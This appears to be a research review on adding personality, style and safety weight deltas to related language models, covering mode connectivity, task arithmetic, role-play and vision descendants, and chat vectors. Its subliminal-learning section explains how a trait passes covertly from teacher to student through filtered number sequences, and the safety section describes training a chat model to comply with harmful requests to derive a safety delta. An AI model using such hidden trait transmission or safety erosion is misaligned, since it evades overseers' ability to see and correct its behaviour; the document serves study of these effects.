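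Language models have many more ways to compute the same thing with different weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several for the transformer, the design behind Llama and Qwen. All of a transformer's layers read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Someone could rotate this stream, correct every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs. Reordering the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words, also leaves the outputs unchanged. So does doubling the weights that lead into a unit of a gated layer and halving the weights that lead out, as in the toy model with the wrong dose.

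These results support the claim that adding a delta to a separately trained model makes little sense. But they count against the stronger claim that separately trained models have nothing in common for a delta to act on. When Li and Shen learned rotations and other corrections for both models in a pair, the barrier nearly vanished for language models with 160 million weights and was small for models with billions. Much of the difference between separately trained models may therefore lie in how they arrange their weights. However, a low barrier doesn't show that the models express extraversion in corresponding ways.

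Direct addition does as badly as the toy example suggests, though the evidence comes from task deltas in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one CLIP model and added the resulting delta to another with the same architecture but different pretraining data. At a coefficient of 1, the second model's accuracy fell by 7.62 points from 49.02% on satellite images, and by 22.00 points from 45.97% on house numbers.

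*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) used another pair of CLIP models and chose the coefficient on validation data. Accuracy on the satellite images went from 49.41% to 49.58%, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reached 98.70%. Choosing the coefficient this way seems to have prevented the damage without transferring the skill. Both papers then adapted the deltas to the new model, with varying success.

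### Models of another shape

The toy models at least had the same number of weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a stream of 3,584. The query matrix in each attention layer has as many rows and columns as the stream has numbers, so it has about 16.8 million entries in the smaller Llama, 67.1 million in the larger one and 12.8 million in Qwen.

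A delta from Llama-3.1-8B can't be added to the 70B model or to Qwen2.5-7B, because their weight matrices have different shapes and the sum is undefined. Most of the 70B model's entries would have no matching entry in the delta, and part of the delta would have no matching entry in Qwen, even though Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are similar in total size.

A developer could crop the delta's matrices or pad them with zeros, and choose which of the target model's 80 layers receive the changes from the original model's 32. The addition would then be possible but not meaningful, because row 500 in one model has no particular relation to row 500 in the other. Plain addition should fail here under both views, so its failure is not evidence against a shared disposition.

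### Why descendants usually escape

A descendant begins as an exact copy of the source, so every unit starts in the same place as in the source. Training then changes the weights in small steps. To swap places, two units would have to pass through something like the useless halfway point between the toy models, and training tends to avoid such points because their loss is high. Fine-tuning also rarely moves the weights far, as Yu and colleagues found when they compared Llama 2 with its fine-tuned versions.

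Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on image models in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were close together, had similar features and made similar mistakes. They also shared a basin, a region of low loss with no barrier inside it. Models trained from random weights were further apart and did not share a basin.

Frankle and colleagues introduced a test for when such a basin forms in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They made two copies of a network, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between the trained copies. In standard vision models, according to *Model Merging* (2026), the barrier vanishes if the copies separate after a short period of shared training. For large language models, Song and Zheng consider a shared pretrained checkpoint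 the most important condition for linear mode connectivity.

However, a shared checkpoint does not guarantee that a delta will fit. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) found that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on language tasks could end up in a small number of separate basins, and that models in different basins tended to generalize differently. Aligning the models' units with the *Git Re-Basin* method left the order of the units unchanged, so a difference in unit order probably did not explain the separation. A descendant could therefore keep its parent's unit order and still have moved to a basin where a delta from the parent fits less well.

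Linear mode connectivity also covers less than adding a delta requires. Let $d$ be the descendant's own change from the source, so that its weights are $\theta + d$. Halfway between the descendant and the trait model are the weights

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + d) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + \phi) = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi$$

which contain only half of each change. The Korean recipe, $\theta + 0.6d + 1.4\phi$, is twice as far from the source as the blend of 30% Korean model and 70% trait model. A low barrier between those two models would say little about a point so far off the line between them. And a barrier measures general loss, so a model could keep a low loss along the whole line while its extraversion score changed a great deal.

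### How distance changes a delta's effect

A short calculation shows what the descendant's own change does to the delta. Let $s(\theta)$ be the trait score of a model with weights $\theta$, and treat it as a smooth function. For small changes, the delta's effect in the descendant is

$$s(\theta + d + \phi) - s(\theta + d) \approx \nabla s(\theta)^\top\phi + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi^\top H\phi + d^\top H\phi$$

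The gradient $\nabla s$ lists how fast the score changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ records how each of those rates changes when another weight moves. The first two terms make up the delta's effect in the source, and only the last one involves the descendant. With a coefficient of 1 in both models, retention is therefore

$$R \approx 1 + \frac{d^\top H\phi}{s(\theta+\phi) - s(\theta)}$$

In the toy example, let the score be model A's output at $x=3$. If further training lowers the first unit's input weight from 1 to 0.9, the delta adds 2.7 instead of 3. The missing 0.3 is the interaction term $d^\top H\phi$, and retention is 0.9. If the weight falls to 0.5, so does retention. If the weight falls below zero, the unit no longer responds to positive numbers and the delta adds nothing, but the formula predicts that the delta lowers the output. The approximation no longer holds at that point,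 and it may also fail after heavy continual pretraining.

The interaction term doubles when a descendant moves twice as far in the same direction, which is the mathematical reason to expect retention to fall with distance. But direction matters too. If training changes only weights that have no bearing on the delta, the term stays at zero however far they move. The term can also have the same sign as the delta's effect in the source, and then the descendant responds more strongly than the source did. The relationship between retention and distance could therefore be noisy even if the fit view were correct. A fairer test would compare descendants at similar distances whose training covered different material.

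By the same calculation, the Korean recipe makes transfer easier. It multiplies the delta's direct effect by 1.4 and the interaction term by 0.84 (0.6 × 1.4), so the interaction is only 60% as large, relative to the direct effect, as it would be in the Korean model as released.

A separately pretrained model has its own gradient, so $\nabla s(\theta)$ is no longer a useful starting point. The delta's first-order effect on that model is the dot product of the delta and the model's gradient, and there is no reason to expect the two to align. Over billions of entries, the positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel, which would explain why Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding a delta directly.

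### Weight disentanglement

If a model's outputs changed in exact proportion to its weights, $H$ would be zero and deltas would never interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether models are close enough to this to explain why task arithmetic works. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks and added all eight deltas to the original. Average accuracy in the smallest model rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they added the same deltas to a first-order approximation of CLIP, which ignores all curvature, accuracy reached only 57.1%. Curvature evidently contributes to the gain, so small weight changes alone cannot explain why the method succeeds.

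They propose a different condition, weight disentanglement. A model meets it if the combined effect of several deltas $\tau_t$ splits into separate pieces:

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = g_0(x) + \sum_t g_t(x;\,\alpha_t\tau_t)$$

Each piece $g_t$ must be zero for inputs that do not belong to task $t$. Adding a delta for satellite images would then not change the model's answers about house numbers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding a second delta changed predictions on the first delta's task. These changes were rare close to the pretrained weights and more common once both coefficients exceeded 1. The best coefficient was usually below 1, so the 1.4 in the Korean recipe looks high, though a personality score may behave differently from a classifier's accuracy.

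The condition suits separate tasks better than it suits personality. If the trait delta's "task" is English small talk, perfect disentanglement would mean that the delta has no effect in Korean. A useful trait delta has to change behavior on the same inputs as the descendant's own training does, and still add its usual effect. In the notation above, $d^\top H\phi$ must be small on the inputs where both changes matter. The CLIP experiments did not test this, but their results make it more plausible.

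One of their experiments is a problem for the simplest version of the fit view. They repeated the procedure from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The separately trained models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but adding their deltas to the shared random start gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Addition failed even though the deltas all came from one set of weights and every position matched. A defender of the fit view could answer that training from scratch moves the weights much further, which makes the interaction terms large. Even so, a shared start was not enough, and pretraining had supplied something that made the deltas combine.

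### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, gives a different kind of evidence that the starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The experimenters prompt a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then remove anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student" model on what is left. When student and teacher began as the same model, the student often came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues did not find this between models that started from different weights.

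In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per student. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals before LoRA training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, and in 50.4% afterward.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the shared start. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount $\Delta$ from $\theta_0$, where the student still is. Let $J$ record how each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's outputs closer, using squared error, changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. This change lines up with the teacher's:

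$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student moves toward the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, even though the prompts are unrelated to it. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student has its own $J$, the gap between the outputs is no longer $J\Delta$, and the guarantee no longer holds. Both *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) note that the theorem covers a single step near the start and does not guarantee that a whole training run stays aligned.

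A cleaner version of the experiment uses handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify them, and the student learns only to copy some of the teacher's extra, unrelated outputs on random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the student then recognizes digits much better than chance, despite never having seen any, but only if it starts from the same initial weights as the teacher.

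The requirement is less strict in language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small base models and varied what teacher and student had in common. It measured the probability that the student would name the teacher's favorite animal. The table shows how many students scored higher than every control student, and the median rise among those that did.

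| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

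The preference transferred across every boundary, so no shared property was necessary. But the effect was far stronger when teacher and student were the same pretrained model. It was much weaker when they shared only the random weights from before pretraining, which suggests that a shared pretrained checkpoint matters more than a shared random start. In OLMo models, the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model, 3.4 when teacher and student shared only their pretraining text, and 2.1 when they shared only their initial weights. What the models learned from that text also seems to have mattered, which is closer to the disposition view.

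Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its numbers. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in a smaller comparison, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities can carry information about animals directly. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost no preference passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one once the researchers excluded animal names.

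Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and did not occur in Llama 3.1, while Tang and colleagues obtained it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. The effect can also depend heavily on the prompt. The Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt it had seen in training. Sun and colleagues probably fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama 3.1 model, so the number experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect on their deltas.

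Blank and colleagues combine parts of both views in their explanation. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing the student's shift along that direction eliminated more than half of the preference it had acquired. Preferences for animals whose direction could not steer the original model did not transfer. So the student needs to represent the preference already, as the disposition view holds. But the traces in the numbers are specific to one model's weights. Steering Qwen toward a preference made Qwen's number sequences easier for Qwen to predict, whereas steering OLMo toward the same preference made those sequences harder for OLMo to predict.

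These experiments give only indirect evidence about added deltas. The student is trained, so it can learn changes that suit its own weights, whereas an added delta is fixed. Since even a trained student benefits strongly from sharing a model with the teacher, a delta may work poorly when added to a different model. But a preference that fails to transfer through number data might still have a close counterpart in the other model, because the data may be what failed to convey it. For two models of the same shape, the direct test would be to add the teacher's weight change to the student and compare the result with what the student learns from the teacher's data.

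## How much expression survives in instruction-tuned and domain-tuned descendants

Domain tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to where they started, so under both views a trait delta should work in a role-playing or vision model, but neither view implies how much of the trait should come through. Sun, Baek and Kim ran the most direct tests, but they weakened each descendant's own training before adding the delta, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Cleaner experiments on safety and writing style give a better idea of what to expect.

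### Role-playing characters

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Character-LLM, a dataset for training models to speak as a particular person. A model trained this way picks up a personality from the character's profile, without anyone specifying its traits. This is a fairly demanding test because the delta may have to overcome a personality the model has already learned. They used DaRE to merge each delta at coefficients of 0.6 and 1.4, then gave each merged model the BFI interview.

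The Beethoven model scored 2.4 for extraversion, below the chat model's 2.80, and 3.9 with the high-extraversion delta. Without the delta, its answer to one question described being shy at times and having felt isolated from its peers as a child. With it, the answer to the same question was "Shy? Me? I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." Some of this answer expresses confidence rather than sociability, but the BFI also counts assertiveness toward extraversion.

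Sun and colleagues report similar results for the other combinations of character and trait that they tried. Their sample answers cover four characters:

| Character | Delta added | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | High extraversion | Prefers composing to social gatherings | Is "a social butterfly" who loves meeting people |
| Hermione Granger | Low neuroticism | Worries about her friends and the fight against Voldemort | Likes to be prepared and doesn't get overly anxious |
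| Voldemort | Low conscientiousness | Is a master of strategy with meticulous plans | Thinks plans are for the weak, and acts instead |
| Isaac Newton | Low openness | Has an active imagination and thinks scientists need one | Relies on reason and observation, not imagination |

The trait changes in the right direction every time, and Voldemort remains as scornful as before, but some of the characterisation seems to be lost. Hermione's first answer mentions Ron, Harry and their mission, while almost any organised person could have given her second. Beethoven's "social butterfly" answer doesn't mention music. A few selected answers can't show how common this loss is. A merged model could lose much of its knowledge of Beethoven's life and still get the same extraversion score, and Sun and colleagues report no test of how well the merged models still know their characters.

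### Reactions to photographs

In the vision model, Llama-3.1-8B-Vision, an image encoder turns a picture into numbers, a projector converts them into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. Only the language model has a counterpart in the source checkpoint, so Sun and colleagues separated it, subtracted the source weights to get its delta, and mixed that delta with a trait delta at 0.6 and 1.4. They then put the merged language model back with the original encoder and projector.

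They took the pictures from PsychoFlickr, a collection of images liked by 300 Flickr users, with each user's Big Five scores. For each of the ten trait levels, they chose 20 images liked by users with matching personalities. The models had to describe how each scene made them feel and why. Ten people compared the high-trait and low-trait models' answers and picked the answer that showed a more favorable impression of the image, or called it a tie.

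Sun and colleagues conclude that the models clearly preferred images that matched their assigned personality. In one example, their high-conscientiousness model responded to a picture of a person tending a tree by describing a sense of responsibility and duty. Their low-conscientiousness model expressed melancholy and described an old man in worn-out clothes.

The judges did not compare either answer with one from the unmodified vision model, so we can't tell from their choices whether the high delta, the low delta or both changed the reactions. A general change of mood could also explain some of the preferences, because an extraverted model might respond more positively than an introverted one to every photograph, regardless of who liked it on Flickr. To rule this out, the preference would have to reverse on images that introverts liked, and each of the other traits would need the same check.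 The test also has no BFI scores, so we can't calculate a retention figure from it.

A more basic uncertainty is how far the language weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Vision had moved from the source checkpoint, which Sun and colleagues do not report. Developers often add vision to a language model by training only the projector and leaving the language weights unchanged. If that happened here, adding a trait delta to the model's language weights is the same as adding it to the source checkpoint. The experiment would still show that a personality learned from text affects descriptions of images, but it would not test whether the trait delta works after further training of the language weights.

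The coefficients may not be comparable between the two experiments either. For the vision model they used TIES instead of DaRE, and TIES as they describe it does not enlarge the remaining entries to make up for the ones it deletes. A coefficient of 1.4 could therefore add a smaller delta to the vision model than to Beethoven.

### The 0.6 and 1.4 coefficients

The role-playing models follow the Korean recipe, $\theta + 0.6d + 1.4\phi$, where $d$ is now the change that character training made to the source weights. Because the recipe removes 40% of that training as well as adding the trait, Beethoven's rise in extraversion has two parts:

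$$\underbrace{s(\theta+0.6d+1.4\phi)-s(\theta+0.6d)}_{\text{adding the delta}}\;+\;\underbrace{s(\theta+0.6d)-s(\theta+d)}_{\text{diluting the character}}$$

Only the total, 1.5, is available. Dilution probably helped here, because character training had made the model less outgoing than the source, and undoing some of that training should make it more outgoing even without a trait delta. If the character were more extraverted than the source, dilution would work against a high-extraversion delta.

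A rough estimate shows how much these choices could matter. In the source, the delta raised extraversion by 1.68 points at a coefficient of 1. At 1.4 the rise must be somewhat larger, but it can't exceed 2.20 because the scale stops at 5. Dividing Beethoven's rise of 1.5 by these two figures gives a retention of 0.68 to 0.89. If the effect of character training is proportional to its strength, removing 40% of it would restore 0.16 of the 0.40 points that the training had taken away. The delta would then account for only 1.34 of the 1.5 points, and retention would fall to between 0.61 and 0.80.

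Even this estimate applies only to a Beethoven model with character training at 0.6 strength. If the shortfall comes from the interaction between the two deltas, it should grow in proportion to the amount of character training. At full strength it would be 1/0.6 times as large, which would put retention between 0.35 and 0.66. These numbers rest on one character, one trait and several assumptions, so they are too uncertain to quote as results. But they show that Beethoven's score is compatible with a delta that keeps most of its effect in an ordinary role-playing model, or one that loses more than half of it.

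Sun and colleagues don't explain why they chose coefficients of 0.6 and 1.4. They may have wanted to keep the total from exceeding 2.0, because when they merged five trait deltas into the source model, its ability to follow instructions declined above that total. Or the trait may have come through too weakly with both coefficients at 1, which would be important evidence for the fit view. The published experiments can't rule this out.

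A few extra runs would settle most of this:

| Missing run | Weights | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted character, no trait | $\theta + 0.6d$ | How much of the change comes from dilution |
| Plain addition | $\theta + d + \phi$ | Retention at full domain strength |
| Larger dose, no dilution | $\theta + d + 1.4\phi$ | Whether a larger dose makes dilution unnecessary |
| Random delta of equal size | $\theta + 0.6d + 1.4r$ | Whether any disturbance of that size shifts the score |

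Sun and colleagues already ran the matching test in the source model, $\theta + 1.4\phi$, when they tried coefficients from 0.1 to 2. It would also help to test the Beethoven model with a prompt telling it to be outgoing. Prompts worked well in the source model, and a developer would have little reason to edit a role-playing model's weights if a sentence in the prompt had the same effect.

The cause of the descendant's skill loss is just as hard to identify. The merged vision models did slightly worse than the original on MMBench, a test of image understanding, but the loss stayed about the same at different scaling coefficients. If the trait delta caused the loss, a larger coefficient should increase it. A constant loss suggests a cause that all the merged models share, possibly dilution of the vision model's own tuning, if that tuning changed the language weights at all.

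### Restoring safety at full domain strength

Experiments on safety avoid the dilution problem. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a value than to a personality trait. Later fine-tuning often weakens this behavior, even when the new data are harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to restore it by adding a safety delta to the fine-tuned model, a method they call RESTA.

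They could not simply subtract a pretrained model from its safety-trained version, because that difference also contains what makes the model helpful. Instead they took Llama-2-7B-Chat, an earlier Meta chat model, and trained it to comply with 100 harmful requests. Subtracting this unsafe model from the original gave the safety delta:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

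They also fine-tuned the original chat model separately on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on school maths. They then added half the safety delta to each descendant and left the domain tuning as it was. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of them, and the table gives the percentages for its descendants.

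| Fine-tuned on | LoRA | LoRA with safety delta | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with safety delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Hindi | 21.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| English | 33.2 | 13.5 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| Code | 46.4 | 20.9 | 27.0 | 3.9 |
| Maths | 31.1 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| Average | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues added safety deltas, at a coefficient of 0.5, to models that kept all their domain tuning. On average, the deltas undid about 87% of the damage from full fine-tuning and 65% of the damage from LoRA. Each training method had its own delta, so the gap could come from differences between the deltas as well as between the descendants.

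Transferring the delta reduced performance on the tasks the models had learned only slightly, by an average of 2.4% for the LoRA models and 0.5% for the fully fine-tuned models, relative to their scores before the transfer. The LoRA coding model lost the most, dropping from 15.9 to 14.6 on a programming test, while the fully fine-tuned maths model improved slightly. The one Chinese-tuned model plotted stayed close to its original performance up to a coefficient of 1, where it was about as safe as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

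The 100 harmful requests came from the same set of 550 questions, which could have inflated the results. But the delta also worked on three other sets of harmful questions. Across these, the average share of harmful answers fell from 19% to 6% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9% to under 2% for fully fine-tuned models. The delta worked less well on a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions, where the share fell from 45% to 24% for two fully fine-tuned models, compared with 10% for the original chat model.

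This is good evidence that a delta tied to a value can work in a descendant with its domain tuning intact. Two features make it an easier case than personality, though. The first is that the safety delta restores something the descendant used to have. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a useful change plus an unwanted step of size $\lambda$ away from safety, so adding the delta with coefficient $\gamma$ leaves

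$$\theta_{\text{ideal}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

and the repair is complete when $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$. An extraversion delta has to take Beethoven somewhere he has never been. It is also impossible to work out retention, because the source model was already so safe that the delta had almost nothing to improve there.

A general reluctance to answer would also look like safety in these tests. The safety delta is a harmful-compliance delta with its sign reversed. When Sun and colleagues subtracted their low-trait deltas, the traits did not rise, and the models lost some of their ability to chat like people. Subtracting harmful compliance may likewise make a model less willing to answer at all, which would raise its score on a test made up entirely of harmful questions. The small losses on domain tasks suggest that this effect was small, but none of the tests counted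 how often the models refused harmless requests.

Later work keeps this approach but changes the delta. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines a weight edit with steering of the model's activations. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2 complied with 42.4% before any intervention, 24.9% with a version of the weight edit alone and 11.8% with the full method. This Llama 2 model had no domain tuning, but the full method also reduced harmful answers in models tuned for maths and code. *LSSF* (2026) starts from an unsafe model, as RESTA does, but extracts only a low-rank part of the safety delta, meaning a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, and adds that to the fine-tuned model. Both methods suggest that researchers no longer see adding the whole delta as the best way to restore safety. Trait deltas could benefit from the same treatment, since much of their content seems to relate to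 conversation in general.

### Style deltas from a pretrained model to its chat version

In the experiments described so far, the source checkpoint was already a chat model. A developer might prefer to learn a trait once on the pretrained model and add it to every chat model built from it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this for writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (2025). They learned deltas on the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B and added them to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from the pretrained model with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

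They did not subtract the pretrained model to get a delta. Instead, they had GPT-4o-mini answer the same 7,000 everyday instructions in two opposite styles, such as concise and verbose. They fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on each set and subtracted one copy from the other:

$$\sigma = \theta_{\text{verbose}} - \theta_{\text{concise}}$$

This helps isolate a trait. Both copies learn to answer instructions, so subtracting one delta from the other largely removes that shared part. If Sun and colleagues' high and low deltas are $c + t$ and $c - t$, where $c$ is conversation in general and $t$ is the trait, subtracting the low delta from the high one leaves $2t$.

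Wang and colleagues also used a measure of transfer that is close to retention. They varied the coefficient, recorded how much the style changed per unit of coefficient, and divided the rate in the chat model by the rate in the style-trained copies of the pretrained model. A larger coefficient therefore can't inflate the ratio the way it can in the Beethoven test. The table gives the ratio for everyday instructions and for school maths problems.

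| Style | How they measured it | Everyday instructions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Vocabulary difficulty | Syllables per word | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Sentence complexity | Distance between grammatically linked words | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Politeness (polite to rude) | Classifier | 0.69 | not tested |
| Sentiment (positive to negative) | Classifier | 0.35 | not tested |

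In a chat model with all its own training in place, the deltas kept an average of about 70% of their effect on everyday instructions. Retention varied too much for one number to describe it, even among deltas of the same kind from the same checkpoint. The sentiment delta lost almost two-thirds of its effect, while the length delta had a larger effect than before. One unit of it added about 199 tokens in the chat model, compared with 163 in the style-trained copies, perhaps because the chat model's answers were already longer and there was more to expand.

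Wang and colleagues suggest that the ratios are mostly below 1 because the chat model starts with a neutral style and has less room to change than a copy trained at one extreme. That may be part of the reason, but preference training could also have lowered the figure for sentiment. Alibaba had trained the chat model to please its users, while the sentiment delta pushes it to be negative, and in OLMo-3, preference training made evil and sycophantic personas harder to bring out. The figure for sentence complexity, 0.51, is harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason why preference training would make a model less likely to write long sentences.

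The deltas kept less than half as much of their effect on maths as on chat. For the three styles tested on both, the average ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.37. Both tests used the same weights, so distance from the source checkpoint can't explain the drop. Wang and colleagues point out that a maths solution leaves less freedom over wording than a chat answer. Anyone testing a medical or coding descendant should therefore compare it with the source model on the same medical or coding questions. Otherwise a low score might reflect the questions rather than the descendant.

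Prompting gave much poorer control over some styles than deltas did. When Wang and colleagues prompted the chat model for a set level of rudeness, the error was about fifty times as large as when they varied the delta's coefficient in the style-trained copies. The rudeness delta kept 69% of its effect in that chat model. Deltas can apparently bring out behavior that a chat model will barely produce on request. This is one reason to use them, but it also calls for caution when the trait is unpleasant.

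Results from one model family may not hold for another, and *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), a study of reasoning skills rather than style, suggests why. The researchers distilled a pretrained model, training it to imitate another model's outputs, and added the resulting weight change, or delta, to chat versions. This worked better for some models than for others. They also distilled each chat version directly and compared the two deltas. The cosine similarity was 0.73 for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B. The deltas were almost equal in length, and transfer was more reliable where the similarity was higher.

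A similarity of 0.73 means that 53% of the borrowed delta's squared length lies along the direction the chat model would have learned if trained directly. For Llama the share is 9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the source checkpoint for the personality deltas, so the low share is a reason not to assume that a trait learned on the pretrained Llama would carry over as well as writing style did in Qwen. However, three models are too few to establish a rule, and two deltas can differ in direction and still have much the same effect.

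### Trait deltas between base and chat models

A brief search found no test of a personality delta learned on a pretrained model and added to its chat version, or the reverse. It also found no 2026 study that moved a persona adapter, a small LoRA add-on trained to give a model a personality, from one fine-tuned model to another. The closest recent work on personalization, *Heirloom* (2026), carries a phone user's personalization to a new base model by passing on the old model's answers instead of the adapter's weights.

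The evidence from activations is mildly encouraging. Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, and it had some effect whichever way they moved it. They also found that a persona direction already separated misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base model, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They claim only that the direction predates chat training, not that it comes from human writing, because developers now include text by chat models in pretraining data. Wherever the direction comes from, the base model seems to have something for a trait delta to act on.

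Testing a trait delta directly would take little compute. Someone could train two copies of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on the high- and low-extraversion dialogues, subtract one from the other, add the difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several coefficients, and compare the results with Sun and colleagues' chat-model deltas. The reverse test, adding a delta learned on the chat model to the pretrained model, needs a different measure because a pretrained model doesn't reliably answer interview questions. The story continuations that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used could show whether the delta makes a character more outgoing.

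## How much expression survives in language-adapted descendants

Developers often adapt an English-based model to another language by continual pretraining, and the best precedent for adding a delta to such a model concerns chat behavior, not personality. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted Meta's pretrained Llama 2 from its chat version:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{Llama-2-chat}} - \theta_{\text{Llama-2}}$$

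This delta contains everything that Meta's chat training changed, including the ability to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues continued pretraining a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the delta at a coefficient of 1. Unlike Sun, Baek and Kim's recipe, theirs did not dilute the Chinese training.

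### A chat delta in Chinese and Korean models

Huang and colleagues also tried the usual way to make a Chinese chat model, which is to fine-tune the adapted model on Chinese prompts and replies. They used about 80,000 pairs generated by GPT-4. They gave each model 80 questions translated into Chinese and had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 10. They ran some of the same comparisons on Chinese-LLaMA, which another group had adapted.

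| Set-up | Traditional Chinese Llama 2 | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then chat delta | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Chinese pretraining, then half the chat delta | not tested | 4.61 |
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning, then chat delta | 7.37 | 7.86 |
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning, then half the chat delta | not tested | 7.89 |
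| Chat model, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | not tested |

The delta alone beat fine-tuning in the Traditional Chinese model but not in Chinese-LLaMA, and combining the two did best in both models. A system prompt, which is a general instruction at the start of a conversation, lowered all four of the Traditional Chinese model's scores but did not change their ranking.

The timing of the chat training also mattered. Llama-2-chat scored 6.46 after further training on Chinese, while the model that was trained on Chinese first and received the chat delta last scored 7.37. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese training weakened some of the chat model's skills. If personality behaves the same way, a developer should adapt a model to the new language before adding the trait delta. This evidence comes from one pair of models and 80 questions, with no human raters.

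Halving the delta lowered the score of Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning from 7.07 to 4.61, but barely changed the score of the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version already scored 7.58 with no delta, so the delta had little to add. The version without fine-tuning is therefore the better guide to how much of the delta is needed, and half was clearly not enough. Huang and colleagues don't give that version's score with no delta, so we can't tell whether half the delta had half the effect or less.

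They also measured toxicity, by having the Traditional Chinese models continue about 2,200 translated passages, many of them likely to provoke offensive text. Perspective API, an automatic rater, gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.16 after Chinese pretraining alone, 0.09 after fine-tuning as well, and 0.07 with the chat delta in place of fine-tuning. The proportion rated 0.5 or higher fell from 0.08 to 0.01 with the delta. (The column heading calls these figures percentages, but they look like fractions.)

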